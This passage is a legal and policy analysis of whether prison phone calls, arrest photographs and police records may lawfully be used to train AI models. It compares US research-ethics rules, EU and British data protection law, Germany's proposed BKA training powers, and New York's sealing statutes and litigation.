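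The FCC justified the change partly by pointing out that companies had categorized their costs inconsistently, so the excluded categories contained some services that calls need, such as blocking forbidden numbers. It also cited reports that some jails had dropped security tools or stopped offering calls, and that one company had withdrawn from four small jails in Arizona and New Mexico. In *Bowing to pressure from jails and companies, FCC raises phone rate caps*, Prison Policy Initiative objects that neither the companies nor the FCC published data to support the claim that the 2024 limits made service unprofitable.

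The cost figures date from a 2023 data collection, so they probably include little of what Securus has since spent on AI. But they cover monitoring and voice identification, and the FCC notes that reported security costs can also include research and the development of software platforms. A family can therefore help pay for a system that learns from the family's own conversations. According to UCC Media Justice, a campaign group that filed briefs in both cases, a federal appeals court upheld most of the 2024 decision in October 2026 but left security costs to a separate case against the 2025 rules. The group expects the court to hear arguments in that case in 2027.

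### Why research ethics protects prisoners

Medical researchers once found prisons convenient, because prisoners were easy to supervise and had few other ways to earn money or favours. The Belmont Report, which a US national commission published in 1979 after a series of research scandals, describes a dilemma about using prisoners as research subjects. Respect for them seems to require letting them volunteer like anyone else, but in prison they may be "subtly coerced" into studies they would otherwise refuse.

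American regulations try to resolve this by adding protections without banning the research. Under 45 CFR 46 Subpart C, a review board must include a prisoner or a prisoners' representative, and most of its other members must have no connection with the prison. Before approving a study, the board must find that:

- the study fits a permitted category, such as low-risk research on the causes of crime or on prisons as institutions
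- the benefits of taking part are not so large, compared with ordinary prison life, that they distort a prisoner's judgement of the risks
- volunteers outside prison would accept the same risks
- the selection is fair, and neither staff nor other prisoners can interfere with it arbitrarily
- researchers explain the study in language the prisoners understand
- parole boards will ignore participation, and prisoners know this in advance
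- researchers have arranged any follow-up care that participants may need.

A study with Securus's design would have trouble meeting several of these conditions. If callers can speak to their children only by letting their calls be used as training data, the benefit is large enough to distort almost anyone's judgement. If callers don't know about the training, no one has explained it to them in language they can understand.

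But the rules probably don't apply to Securus. Subpart C mainly covers research that the US health department conducts or funds, so it usually doesn't apply to a company that spends its own money. The general federal rules also define research as work meant to produce generalisable knowledge, which may not include building a product for a customer. Since their 2018 revision, they have excluded the analysis of records by or for a criminal justice agency if the law authorises the activity and its only purpose is criminal justice.

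Reusing old records can fall outside the rules even at a university. The general rules cover only living people whom the researcher can identify, not the dead or people in properly anonymised files. A board can waive consent for some low-risk studies that would otherwise be impracticable. Subpart C protects people held in jails and prisons, including those awaiting trial, but usually not people on probation at home.

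These limits made sense because the rules were meant mainly to protect people from experiments on their bodies, and reading an old file is usually much less dangerous. But they can have odd results. A researcher with a federal health grant who wants to interview 20 prisoners about their phone calls needs a board to make all seven findings, while a company may need none of them to train a model on seven years of those calls.

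### Arrest photographs in government face recognition tests

In March 2019 the researchers Os Keyes, Nikki Stevens and Jacqueline Wernimont reported in Slate that NIST, the US standards agency, tested face recognition on images of exploited children, visa applicants, travellers, and people who had been arrested and had since died, none of whom had consented. Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals* summarised their findings. One collection, the Multiple Encounter Dataset, contained police photographs taken before any trial. Black people appeared in 47.5% of its photographs but made up 12.6% of the US population.

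NIST replied that other agencies had collected the data for their own missions, and that its own use had complied with human subject protection review and the applicable regulations. The Department of Homeland Security kept the images of exploited children and never transferred them to NIST. This reply addresses security and review well, but NIST didn't claim that the people in the photographs had agreed to the use. Review under rules that protect only the living also offers little to people who have died.

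The 47.5% figure can support either side. It shows that this use falls disproportionately on Black Americans, because police arrest them more often. But NIST's 2019 study of demographic differences, whose data included American arrest photographs, needed many Black faces to show that many algorithms falsely matched Black and Asian people more often than white people. That finding has helped people who want to restrict the technology. Photographs donated by volunteers might have shown the same thing, though probably with far fewer people.

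Keyes, Stevens and Wernimont wanted more regulation, and did not think more diverse datasets were the main solution. They wanted the policies written by ethicists and by advocates for immigrants, children and other marginalised groups instead of by NIST. NIST also let others download some of the collections, which is harder to defend than testing algorithms on them. An agency can run every algorithm on its own computers and publish only the scores, but once it releases the photographs it can't control who uses them or for what.

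### Is lawful authority a better standard?

A police chief might reply that policing has never depended on the consent of suspects. Officers arrest, search and fingerprint people against their will, and a burglar who could withdraw his fingerprints would do so. In Britain, "policing by consent" means that the public as a whole accepts police authority, not that each suspect gives permission. European data protection law also gives police legal grounds other than consent. On this view, the important questions are whether a law authorises the use and whether somebody independent oversees it.

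This is mostly right. Asking suspects and prisoners for consent could even make things worse, because an agency could treat a signature given under pressure as settling the matter. But authority for one act doesn't automatically extend to another. An officer's power to search Daniel for a stolen phone doesn't include the power to publish the pictures on it. Likewise, a prison's authority to record calls for security doesn't obviously allow a company to build a product from the recordings and sell it to other prisons.

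An agency that does without consent also needs another way to provide what consent would have given people.

| What consent gives a person | What could replace it | What Securus callers had |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the use | A public notice that names the records, the purpose and the contractors | Notice that calls were recorded |
| The power to refuse | A law that specifically covers training, and an independent body that can stop it before it starts | Recording rules set by prisons, which are also the company's customers |
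| The power to withdraw | Deletion dates and a way to challenge the use | No direct answer about opting out |
| A chance to weigh the benefit | Published evidence of what the model achieves and how often it is wrong | General claims, without a case from the new models |

Some records probably need a firmer rule than case-by-case approval. Calls between lawyers and their clients should stay out of training data whatever the expected benefit, because clients who suspect someone is listening may not tell their lawyers the truth. Victims can be asked for consent in a way that suspects can't, so the argument from policing is a weak reason not to ask them.

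Independent oversight is the hardest part to provide. The FCC examined who should pay for monitoring calls, but not whether companies should train models on them. Lawmakers could decide that, but they have little reason to listen to prisoners, because most convicted prisoners in Britain and in nearly every American state can't vote. For this reason, Subpart C's requirement that a review board include a prisoner or a prisoners' representative would be worth copying, even where nobody asks prisoners for consent.

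## What do European and British law allow?

Police in Europe can train a model on Daniel's record without his consent, but only if a law authorises the training and the training is necessary and proportionate. Legislators wrote most police laws without AI training in mind, so the usual dispute is whether a general power to keep and use records covers it. In Germany, this dispute arose over 4.8 million police photographs, and legislators have responded by writing express powers to train on police data.

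Suppose for now that Daniel's file belongs to a police force in the EU. British law is still much the same, because the UK adopted these rules before leaving the EU.

### Which set of rules applies?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, governs most uses of personal data. The Law Enforcement Directive, adopted the same year, applies instead when police, prosecutors, criminal courts and prisons use data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime or to carry out sentences. The same record can fall under either law, depending on who uses it and why.

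| Who trains the model | Purpose | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Police force | A tool for its own investigators | Law Enforcement Directive |
| Company acting on the force's instructions | The same tool | Law Enforcement Directive |
| Company deciding for itself | A product to sell to other customers | GDPR |
| University | A study of reoffending | Usually the GDPR |

The first row is slightly uncertain. Building a tool for investigators is more naturally read as serving the purpose of investigation, but a lawyer could argue that training a model falls outside the directive because it doesn't solve any crime. The second and third rows can also be hard to tell apart. A company that trains a model for one police force and then sells the improved version elsewhere has started to pursue a purpose of its own.

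That change matters because Article 10 of the GDPR allows the use of data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority, or where a law authorises it and protects the people concerned. A company can't train on a set of convictions merely because it has a commercial interest in doing so. This is largely true even if the records are public. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice considered a Latvian law that let anyone find out a driver's penalty points. It held that the points were data about offences and that the GDPR did not allow Latvia to disclose them so freely.

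### When can police use records for a new purpose?

Police took Daniel's photograph to identify him and investigate a robbery. Article 4(2) of the Law Enforcement Directive allows them to use it for another law enforcement purpose only if a law authorises them to process such data for that purpose and the processing is necessary and proportionate to it. Article 8 requires that law to specify at least its objectives, the data that police may process and the purposes of the processing.

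The EU Court of Justice defines purposes quite narrowly. In a 2022 Bulgarian case, it held that investigating an offence and prosecuting someone for it were different purposes, even though one normally leads to the other. If prosecution needs its own authority, training a face recognition model on a photograph probably does not share the purpose for which police took it.

On testing, police can reasonably reply that every organisation tests its computer systems and nobody expects parliament to pass a law before each upgrade. The court showed some sympathy for this argument in a 2022 ruling under the GDPR. Digi, a Hungarian internet provider, had copied customers' data into a test database to fix a fault, and a hacker later got into the copy. The court ruled that such testing could be compatible with the purpose for which Digi had collected the data, but that Digi could not keep the copy for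 longer than the testing required.

That ruling helps a police force that wants to check whether its existing search system still works. It offers less support for training, which uses people's records to build something new, and none for keeping a test copy in case it proves useful later.

### What does "strictly necessary" demand?

Article 10 of the directive sets a higher standard for special category data, which includes ethnic origin, health, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. Police may process such data only where "strictly necessary", with appropriate safeguards, and normally only where a law authorises it.

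Criminal convictions are not on the list, so Daniel's robbery conviction has to meet only the ordinary test of necessity. His ethnicity and anything he told a probation officer about depression have to meet the stricter one. A photograph of him is ordinary personal data, but it becomes biometric data, subject to the stricter test, once software turns it into a template that can identify him.

In the leading ruling, from January 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that police can't automatically collect photographs, fingerprints and DNA from everybody accused of an intentional offence that the state prosecutes. Bulgarian law required this, and a woman accused of taking part in a tax fraud had refused to comply. The court said police must show that they need the data for a specific aim and that less intrusive data would not be enough. When the case returned in November 2024, the court added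 that the police must make this assessment themselves, and that a judge can't make it for them afterwards.

These rulings are about collecting data from one person, and they don't fit training well. Police could never show that Daniel's photograph in particular was strictly necessary, because a model trained without it would be almost identical. Applied to each person separately, the test would ban all training on biometric data. It makes more sense to apply it to the whole dataset and ask how many people the developers need, from which groups, and whether volunteers or artificial images would do.

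The learning curve described earlier could supply part of the answer. In that example, the first 1,200 people added from the smaller group narrowed the gap twice as much as the next 4,800, so a force might be able to justify adding the first batch but not the second. Courts have not settled how small a gain is too small, but a force that never drew the curve would struggle to show that it had considered whether the gain was large enough.

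### How long can police keep the data?

The European Court of Human Rights, which covers Britain as well as the EU, has limited how long police can keep biometric records. Its first major ruling on this was *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* in 2008. S. was 11 when police arrested him for attempted robbery, and a court acquitted him. Prosecutors dropped a harassment case against Michael Marper. Police kept the fingerprints and DNA of both indefinitely. The judges accepted that a larger database had helped to solve crimes, but held unanimously that such "blanket and indiscriminate" retention violated the right to private life.

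In *Gaughran v. the United Kingdom* (2020), the court extended this reasoning to people with convictions. Police in Northern Ireland had kept a man's DNA profile, fingerprints and photograph indefinitely after he was convicted of drink driving, without considering how minor the offence was. He had no real way to have the decision reviewed. The court also noted that face recognition had made an old photograph more intrusive than when police took it.

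The judges in *Gaughran* also observed that if police could justify keeping data on the grounds that more data prevents more crime, they could justify storing information on the whole population. This doesn't rule out a large training set, but a police force needs a better justification for one than the claim that more data is always better.

The court allows some retention. Later in 2020, in *P.N. v. Germany*, it allowed police to keep, for five years, photographs and fingerprints of a man with a long criminal record, partly because he could ask for a review.

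The EU Court of Justice reached a similar position in January 2024. Bulgaria kept biometric and genetic data on people convicted of intentional offences until they died. The man who challenged this had received a suspended sentence for lying as a witness and had later been legally rehabilitated. The court held that police must periodically review whether they still need such data, and that people must be able to have it erased when police no longer need it. In a Czech case in November 2025, however, the court accepted that national law need not set a maximum retention period if police carry out proper reviews.

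These cases are all about police databases, but the duty to delete data that is no longer needed applies to a training copy too. It is less clear what happens to a model already trained on the data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said in a December 2024 opinion that a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it is insignificant. A reconviction tool with 40 weights would probably meet that test, but a language model trained on a few thousand case files might not. The force could then have to treat the language model itself as a record about Daniel.

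### Does the AI Act let developers collect ethnicity to check for bias?

Developers can't compare a tool's errors between ethnic groups without knowing or estimating people's ethnicity, which is special category data. The EU's AI Act of 2024 addresses this for "high-risk" systems, which include most tools that help police to assess the risk of reoffending or to identify people by their faces. Article 10(5) allows providers to process special category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if they meet six conditions:

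- other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not do the job
- technical limits prevent reuse, and the provider protects the data with strong security, such as pseudonymisation
- only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it
- nobody outside the provider receives or sees the data
- the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
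- the provider records why it needed the data and why other data was not enough.

This permission does not cover criminal records. The act defines special categories by referring to the lists in the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive, and neither list includes convictions. If a company wanted to check whether its reconviction tool wrongly flags more Black people than white people, Article 10(5) of the act could allow it to use Daniel's ethnicity. To use his conviction, the company would need separate authority, either under Article 10 of the GDPR, which restricts the use of conviction data, or through the police.

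The EU has since revised the rule through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The Commission wanted to move the permission into a new Article 4a, extend it to systems that are not high-risk, let organisations that use AI rely on it as well as those that build it, and replace "strictly necessary" with "necessary". Data protection authorities objected to the weaker wording, and negotiators for the European Parliament and member states restored strict necessity in a compromise they reached in May 2026. The compromise also postponed the main duties for police and justice systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The permission now covers more systems, but the definition of special categories still leaves out convictions, so the permission doesn't cover any more of Daniel's criminal record than before.

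Article 10 also requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete. This could lead a provider with few examples from one group to collect more, but any further collection must still comply with the GDPR and the directive, which the AI Act leaves in place.

### Germany's 4.8 million photographs

In 2019 Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) tested four face recognition products on about 4.8 million police photographs of some 3 million people. Such a test needs at least two pictures of the same person, so that the software can use one to search for the other. The police database already contained many pairs, because officers photograph some people more than once.

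The BKA treated the project as scientific research, for which section 21 of the BKA Act allows it to reuse personal data. The federal data protection commissioner's office did not accept this as a sufficient legal basis. Both positions are understandable. The tests measured error rates and a research institute took part, but comparing commercial products to decide whether to replace the current one is closer to purchasing than to research. If every product comparison counted as research, the limits on reusing data for new purposes would restrict very little.

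Heise online reported that the police gave the photographs to the institute, while the BKA maintained that it had kept control of them. If researchers worked under police instructions on police computers, the institute was helping with the BKA's own data processing. But if the institute received a copy, the BKA had disclosed millions of people's data and needed legal authority for that too.

Measuring a miss rate of about 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point takes roughly 38,000 searches, far fewer than the 4.8 million photographs the BKA used. But false matches become more common as the gallery grows. If an algorithm wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million, a search of 40,000 photographs produces a false match about one time in 25, while a search of 4.8 million produces about five on average. A full-size gallery therefore shows how a product would behave in practice. The BKA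 could have tried to estimate this from smaller tests, and under strict necessity it would have to explain why that wasn't good enough.

In September 2025 a person whose photograph was in the police database sued the BKA over the tests, with support from the Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers. The dispute is over whether police could lawfully run tests on this scale without a law that mentioned such tests. A new law would not settle whether the 2019 tests were lawful, but it could make such tests lawful in future.

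### Powers that mention training

Some German states already have such laws. In 2025 Baden-Württemberg added section 57a to its police act, which expressly allows the state's police to develop, train and test IT products with personal data. Berlin's new section 42d also permits using personal data for training and testing, according to heise's *Berlin*.

The federal government wants similar powers for the BKA and the Federal Police, a separate force that guards borders, railways and airports. The government's bill "to strengthen digital investigative powers in police work", *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026), would add two paragraphs to section 22 of the BKA Act and nearly identical ones to the law on the Federal Police.

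| Question | What the bill provides for the BKA |
|---|---|
| Which data? | Personal data the BKA already holds |
| For what? | Developing, checking, changing or training IT products, including self-learning systems |
| When? | When its tasks require it, "in particular" because it needs unaltered data, or because anonymising or pseudonymising would be impossible or take disproportionate effort |
| What can't it use for training? | Data from bugging homes or secretly hacking devices |
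| Who can receive the data? | Public bodies and companies in Germany and the rest of the EU, and police and justice authorities elsewhere |
| What must recipients do? | Keep the data secret and secure, and use it only for the permitted development, testing or training |
| What about bias? | The BKA must ensure that no discriminatory algorithms develop or come into use |

The words "in particular" weaken the third row by turning its two reasons into examples, so the BKA could offer a different one. The first reason is easy to satisfy, since a developer can usually argue that real data works better. The bill requires only that the processing be necessary. The stricter test for biometric data presumably still applies through Germany's general data protection law, but an officer who read only section 22 wouldn't know that.

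The new paragraphs set no deletion date for the training copy and don't require a judge or a senior official to approve a project. Other parts of the bill are stricter. The BKA's president, a deputy or a legally qualified official must order each automated analysis of police data, and the BKA can't send personal data to anyone else to carry it out. The BKA normally needs a court order to have a body outside the EU run a face search. Oddly, it could need a judge's approval to search for one suspect but not to send millions of photographs to a software company. The rules probably differ because an analysis or a search can lead directly to action against someone and training can't, but that doesn't make the transfer safer.

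The Bundesregierung defends the training power on practical grounds, explaining that developing software can take several rounds of testing, some of which may need pseudonymised or real data. It also calls the new paragraph an "express legal basis". That phrase suggests the government saw a need for clearer authority, though it is not an admission that the 2019 tests were unlawful.

In its explanation of the analysis power, the government relies on the AI Act to prevent discrimination, and cites the rule that training data must be representative, free of errors and complete. It leaves out the phrase "to the best extent possible". That phrase makes the protection a good deal weaker than the government's summary suggests, but without it the rule would forbid most training on arrest records, which are neither complete nor free of errors. The bill itself bans discriminatory algorithms but doesn't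 specify how the BKA would find them. German crime statistics record nationality rather than ethnicity, so a check that used only those categories would miss discrimination between German citizens.

### Who supports the German bill, and has it passed?

Police organisations broadly support the wider package, which also covers face searches on the internet and automated analysis of police data. The detectives' association BDK welcomed the plans in *Wenn Kriminalität digital wird, muss der Staat nachziehen* (2026), arguing that serious crime is now largely digital and international. At a parliamentary hearing in September, the BKA's vice-president, Martina Link, called the powers up to date and praised their technology-neutral wording. Such wording means parliament does not have to amend the law for each new kind of software, but it also makes it hard for parliament to judge what it is authorising.

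GFF (2026), a civil liberties group that brings test cases, objected to the training power because police data could go to private companies for AI training. It also said the draft did nothing to protect the most sensitive police data from leaks, misuse or manipulation when police use private companies' software. The bill's training clauses do contain a duty to prevent unauthorised access, but only in general terms.

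*Rechtsstaat stärken, Grundrechte schützen*, a motion by Green members of parliament (von Notz, Mihalic and colleagues, 2026), calls on the government not to train AI on personal data that the state has collected using its official powers. It warns that the bill would allow training on data from phone taps, secret filming and undercover officers. The exclusion in the table would not prevent this, because it covers only data from bugged homes and hacked devices. The exclusion also mentions training but not testing, so on its wording the BKA might be able to test software in-house on recordings from a bugged home, although it could not send them to a company.

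Article 4(2) of the directive allows data to be used for a new purpose if a law authorises it and the use is necessary and proportionate. The Greens' argument that the training power is incompatible with data protection principles is therefore too sweeping as a general claim, but their objection to the breadth of this particular power is stronger. They propose developing police tools in a supervised "sandbox" under Article 59 of the AI Act instead, where the data stays under the authorities' control. This proposal is slightly at odds with their objection, because a sandbox for police AI may itself involve training on police data.

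Von Notz and colleagues also point to an October 2024 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court faulted the rules for storing data in the shared police database. One problem was that police could store data about people who were only suspects without sufficient reason to expect that it would be needed. A power to train on whatever data the BKA "already holds" can be sound only if the storage rules are.

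The hearing on 21 September 2026 went badly for the government. Koever (2026), in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*, reported that almost all of the experts who did not represent the police, out of eight in total, wanted changes to the proposals, and some wanted parliament to drop them. The data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, was among those who raised concerns about fundamental rights. But the discussion was mainly about face searches and data analysis, so it is weak evidence of what the experts thought about training.

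The bill does not appear to have become law. The cabinet proposed it in April 2026. The Bundesrat (2026), which represents the states, raised no objections on 12 June, and the Bundestag first debated the bill on 8 July, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundestag berät über neue Digitalbefugnisse für die Polizei* (2026). The September hearing is the last clear step, with no sign of a final vote, so the conditions above come from the government's original bill.

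The training bill is separate from the new Federal Police Act, which it would amend. The Bundestag passed that act on 25 September, as n-tv's *Bundespolizei bekommt neue Befugnisse* (2026) reported.

### How long do British police keep records?

Daniel's real file is in Birmingham, where Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 applies in place of the Law Enforcement Directive. Police there also need legal authority to use data for a new purpose, and they can use biometric data only when strictly necessary. Britain is still bound by the human rights rulings but not by the EU court's recent ones, and it has no equivalent of the AI Act. To check a product for bias, a company can instead rely on a provision that lets organisations use data on ethnicity and a few other characteristics to monitor equality of treatment. Police forces have a related duty, which the Court of Appeal applied to face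 recognition in *Bridges*.

Part 3 also allows some research and statistical work for law enforcement purposes, but not in connection with decisions about a particular person. This may be one reason the Ministry of Justice stressed that its violence study would not affect anyone's case. If the ministry turned the study's model into a working tool, it would probably need a different legal basis for using the same records.

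After *S. and Marper*, Parliament set fixed rules for DNA and fingerprints in the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 but left out photographs. The main differences in England and Wales, for adults with no earlier convictions, are as follows.

| Outcome | DNA profile and fingerprints | Custody image |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested for a minor offence and not convicted | Police must delete them | Police should normally delete it if the person asks |
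| Charged with a serious offence and not convicted | Three years, and a court can add two | The same |
| Convicted | Police can keep them indefinitely | Police review it periodically, and the person can ask for deletion after a set time |

If the jury had acquitted Daniel of robbery, the police would have had to delete his DNA profile and fingerprints after three years unless a court gave them longer. His photograph could have stayed until somebody reviewed it or he asked them to remove it. The Home Office introduced the right to ask in 2017, five years after the High Court ruling on unconvicted people. The right is a weak protection because it depends on people knowing about it and using it, which partly explains why forces still hold millions of these images.

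The bottom row also raises a question about *Gaughran*, a case from Northern Ireland. Indefinite retention after a conviction has a similar weakness in England and Wales, where the rule for DNA and fingerprints ignores how serious an adult's offence was.

A code of practice governs most other police records. The current version, from 2023, allows forces to keep information only for a policing purpose, such as preventing crime or bringing offenders to justice, and requires them to review whether they still need it. The College of Policing's guidance sets the timetable:

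| Type of case | When the force reviews the record |
|---|---|
| The most serious cases and people who pose a high risk | Every ten years, and the force can keep it until the person would be 100 |
| Other sexual, violent or serious offences | After ten years without further police contact of concern |
| Everything else | After six years, when the force can delete it automatically |

These periods help explain why the ministry's analysts complained that police forces had deleted records the analysts wanted. A minor incident from early 2015 could have reached its six-year limit in 2021, the year the prime minister commissioned the work. The Police National Computer keeps convictions until a person would be 100, so the study could look much further back for convictions than for incidents that never led to a charge. Many of the missing records would have been about people who had never been convicted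 of anything, though a researcher may see their absence as a gap in the data.

It is unclear whether police can train a model on the custody images they do keep. Section 64A of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allows them to use a photograph for purposes "related to" preventing or detecting crime, investigating offences, prosecuting people or enforcing sentences. Training a police face recognition system is arguably one of those purposes. But Parliament wrote the section with identifying suspects in mind, and no British court seems to have decided whether it also covers using Daniel's face to improve a product a company will sell to someone else.

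## What does United States law allow?

An American police force can generally train a model on its records unless a law forbids it, whereas a German force needs a law that permits it. No single federal statute settles when a police or court record may become training data, so the answer depends on which agency made the record, who paid for its computer system, how the case ended, and what the agency agreed with its software supplier. Resheff, Witt and colleagues (2026), in *The Data Justice Act*, call the existing protections "piecemeal and limited in scope" and propose a model statute to fill the gaps.

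Suppose now that Daniel lives in New York, that city police arrested him for the robbery, and that prosecutors later dropped the charge.

### Publicity about arrests

The federal Constitution gives him little help. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Paul v. Davis* (1976). Before Christmas 1972, two Kentucky police chiefs sent about 800 merchants a five-page flyer of "active shoplifters", with their names and arrest photographs. The flyer included Edward Davis, a newspaper photographer who had pleaded not guilty to shoplifting and whose case was still pending. A judge dismissed the charge shortly after the flyer went out. Davis kept his job, but his supervisor warned him not to get into a similar situation again.

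Davis lost by five votes to three. The majority held that damage to his reputation, without the loss of something more tangible such as a job, did not deprive him of "liberty" or "property". They also rejected his privacy claim, because the state had only publicised an official act, his arrest, and had not restricted anything he did in private.

Police can send a man's photograph to 800 shops without violating the Constitution, so a constitutional claim over adding it to a training set that no shopkeeper sees looks weak. The majority noted that Davis seemed to have a defamation claim under state law, but defamation requires a false statement, and Daniel was in fact arrested. Someone who stays in jail because of a risk score has lost something tangible, but his claim would be about the score, and the people whose records trained the tool couldn't bring that claim for him.

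### Rap sheets and practical obscurity

Statutes can protect more than the Constitution does. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), journalists had asked the FBI for the rap sheet of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. A rap sheet lists a person's arrests, charges, convictions and time in prison. Much of that information was already public in the files of local courts and police stations.

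The judges still let the FBI withhold the rap sheet under a privacy exemption in the Freedom of Information Act. According to U.S. Department of Justice guidance, they saw it as a compilation of "otherwise hard-to-obtain information". They made this a general rule for private citizens' rap sheets, so nobody has to weigh each request separately. Justice Harry Blackmun doubted that a blanket rule was wise. Vile (2009), in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, recounts Blackmun's example of a congressional candidate convicted of tax fraud, whose record voters might reasonably want to see.

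A training set is also a compilation, usually a far larger one, so the ruling's reasoning supports limits on bulk reuse. But the ruling itself only lets a federal agency refuse a request from outside. It doesn't stop the FBI from training a model on its own files, or state courts from selling the underlying records in bulk, as Wisconsin's did to Ash and colleagues.

### Federal rules on police files

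The Privacy Act of 1974 comes closest to a general rule, but it covers federal agencies and not the New York police. Federal law enforcement agencies can also exempt whole record systems from its requirements on accuracy, purpose and openness. Resheff and colleagues note that Congress expected to deal with this gap in later legislation but never did. Agencies can't exempt themselves from the act's limits on disclosure, but those limits permit any "routine use" that an agency has announced and that is compatible with its reason for collecting the data.

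Several narrower rules cover particular files. Three of them are in Title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR).

| Rule | What it covers | What it requires for copies |
|---|---|---|
| 28 CFR Part 20 | Criminal histories, including those in state and local systems built with certain federal money | Researchers and contractors need an agreement that limits their use of arrests without a conviction |
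| 28 CFR Part 22 | Identifiable data from research that the Justice Department funds | Researchers must eventually destroy the data or separate it from people's identities |
| 28 CFR Part 23 | Federally funded intelligence files that several agencies share | Agencies must confirm or delete each entry within five years, and tell other agencies about corrections |
| FBI security policy | Information from the FBI's criminal justice systems | Contractors must meet the same security standards as police |

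Part 20 matters most to Daniel because his case ended without a conviction. Police could give his arrest record to a university, but only under an agreement that limits its use to research or statistics and sets penalties for violations. They could also give the record to a company that provides a service they need. The company may only use the record for the purpose for which police shared it, though its lawyers could argue that improving the software is part of the service.

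If the record turned out to be wrong, police would have to notify any other criminal justice agencies they knew had received it. The rule doesn't require them to notify the university or the company. Part 20 restricts the sharing of conviction records much less. It doesn't cover court records of public proceedings, so it would not have applied to the Wisconsin dataset.

The FBI's policy is mainly about security. It requires encryption, access logs and fingerprint-based background checks for people who can open the data. The policy would bar a company from giving FBI records to unvetted freelancers, as Flock did with its camera footage. But most camera footage contains nothing from an FBI system, so the policy doesn't cover it. The restrictions also end once an agency lawfully makes the information public, for example in court.

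The three regulations date largely from the 1970s to the 1990s and don't mention trained models. As in Europe, whether a model still counts as a record about someone probably depends on how much it retains about them, but no American court seems to have decided the question.

### Sealing laws and the copies they reach

States decide whether most old records stay open. At least twelve have passed "clean slate" laws, which seal some records automatically. New York's took effect in November 2024 and gives the courts until November 2027 to seal eligible convictions. Misdemeanours generally become eligible three years after sentencing, and felonies eight years after sentencing or release from prison. Police can still use sealed convictions in their work, so a record closed to an employer may still be available to a police data analyst as training data.

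An older New York statute, from 1976, is much stricter. It applies when a case ends in the person's favour, as Daniel's did. It closes the record to police as well, unless a court orders otherwise or one of six exceptions applies. Police must destroy his photographs and fingerprints or return them to him.

The statute also covers duplicates held by police, prosecutors and courts. If police sent his photograph to an agency outside the state, they must ask for its return or destruction, but they only have to ask. The provision doesn't mention universities or companies. If a company only stores the file for the police, a court might treat it as still belonging to the police. A copy that the company has moved into its own training set is a harder case. Published court opinions stay public whatever happens to the rest of the file.

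Rules for children are usually stricter, but they vary in the same way. Federal law protects juvenile records in federal cases, but states handle most cases involving children. New York's family court statute automatically seals arrest records when the case ends in the child's favour. When a judge finds that the child committed the offence, the court decides whether to seal the record.

*N.C. v City of New York* (2025), a case in the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court, concerns allegations that police kept using records of arrests that should have been sealed. The city did not dispute that at least 2,500 arrests from 2019 to 2022 should have been sealed. In October 2025 the judge let the case proceed on behalf of everyone with such a record. The Legal Aid Society, which brought the case, says it is ongoing.

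### The New York sealed records case

In 2018, the Bronx Defenders, a public defence organisation, brought a similar case about adults, suing the city over police use of sealed arrests. According to The Bronx Defenders' *R.C. v. The City of New York*, police made at least 820,000 arrests between 2014 and 2016, and more than 400,000 of them should be sealed. Over 330,000 of the sealed arrests were of Black or Latino people and 50,000 were of white people. If the department had trained a model on all its arrests from those years, about half the examples would have come from records that the 1976 statute closes.

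A judge dismissed the claim that police had violated due process under the state constitution but allowed the claims under the sealing statutes, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *R.C. v. City of New York*. In September 2021 a second judge, Lyle Frank, issued a preliminary injunction barring police from using sealed arrest records in investigations without a court order or a statutory exception. About 800 officers had access to more than 3.5 million of these records at the time, City Limits reported. Frank wrote that "once a sealed document is seen it cannot be unseen", as quoted in The Bronx Defenders' *In a Win for Millions of New Yorkers*.

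The New York Supreme Court's ruling in *R.C. v City of New York* (2023) offers the clearest lesson for training data. At a press conference in August 2022, city officials discussed reoffending by describing the arrests of ten people without naming them. The city argued that the injunction in the case allowed police to use sealed arrests for statistical purposes. The court disagreed, holding that leaving out the names made no difference because staff had opened sealed records to gather the information. Police could still use totals that were unrelated to anyone's identity and that they could have compiled when they made the arrests.

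On this reasoning, analysts who opened Daniel's sealed file to build a dataset would break the rule even if they removed his name. But if they had copied the file while his case was still open, they wouldn't have needed to open a sealed record, and the ruling doesn't cover what should happen to the copy once the court seals the original.

In late March 2023 Frank ordered police to create versions of sealed records without identifying details, list the staff who could see the originals, and audit themselves twice a year. The New York Appellate Division threw out the plan in *R.C. v. City of New York* (2024). The court found it premature because Frank had ordered permanent changes before establishing how far police had broken the law. It also found the plan too broad, because the plaintiffs had asked him to stop law enforcement use of the records and the plan also covered statistics and oversight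 of officers.

The 2021 injunction remains in force, and the case went back for fact-finding. The 2024 decision appears to be the latest ruling. Appeal judge Peter Moulton dissented in part because he would not have ruled out the de-identified records as a remedy. He pointed out that nobody knew how the department compiled the many statistics it must publish, or whether it used sealed records to do so.

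The dispute over de-identified records matters for fairness. A dropped charge is weak evidence that someone committed a crime, so removing sealed arrests from a training set may improve its labels. But a researcher who wants to know whether police arrest one group on weaker evidence than another needs those arrests. The appeals court did not settle whether police may use them for that purpose.

### What vendors' contracts allow

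Companies often store body camera footage and draft reports on their servers, and the federal rules above do not cover much of this material. Whether a company can use the uncovered material to improve its products depends mostly on its contract with the police.

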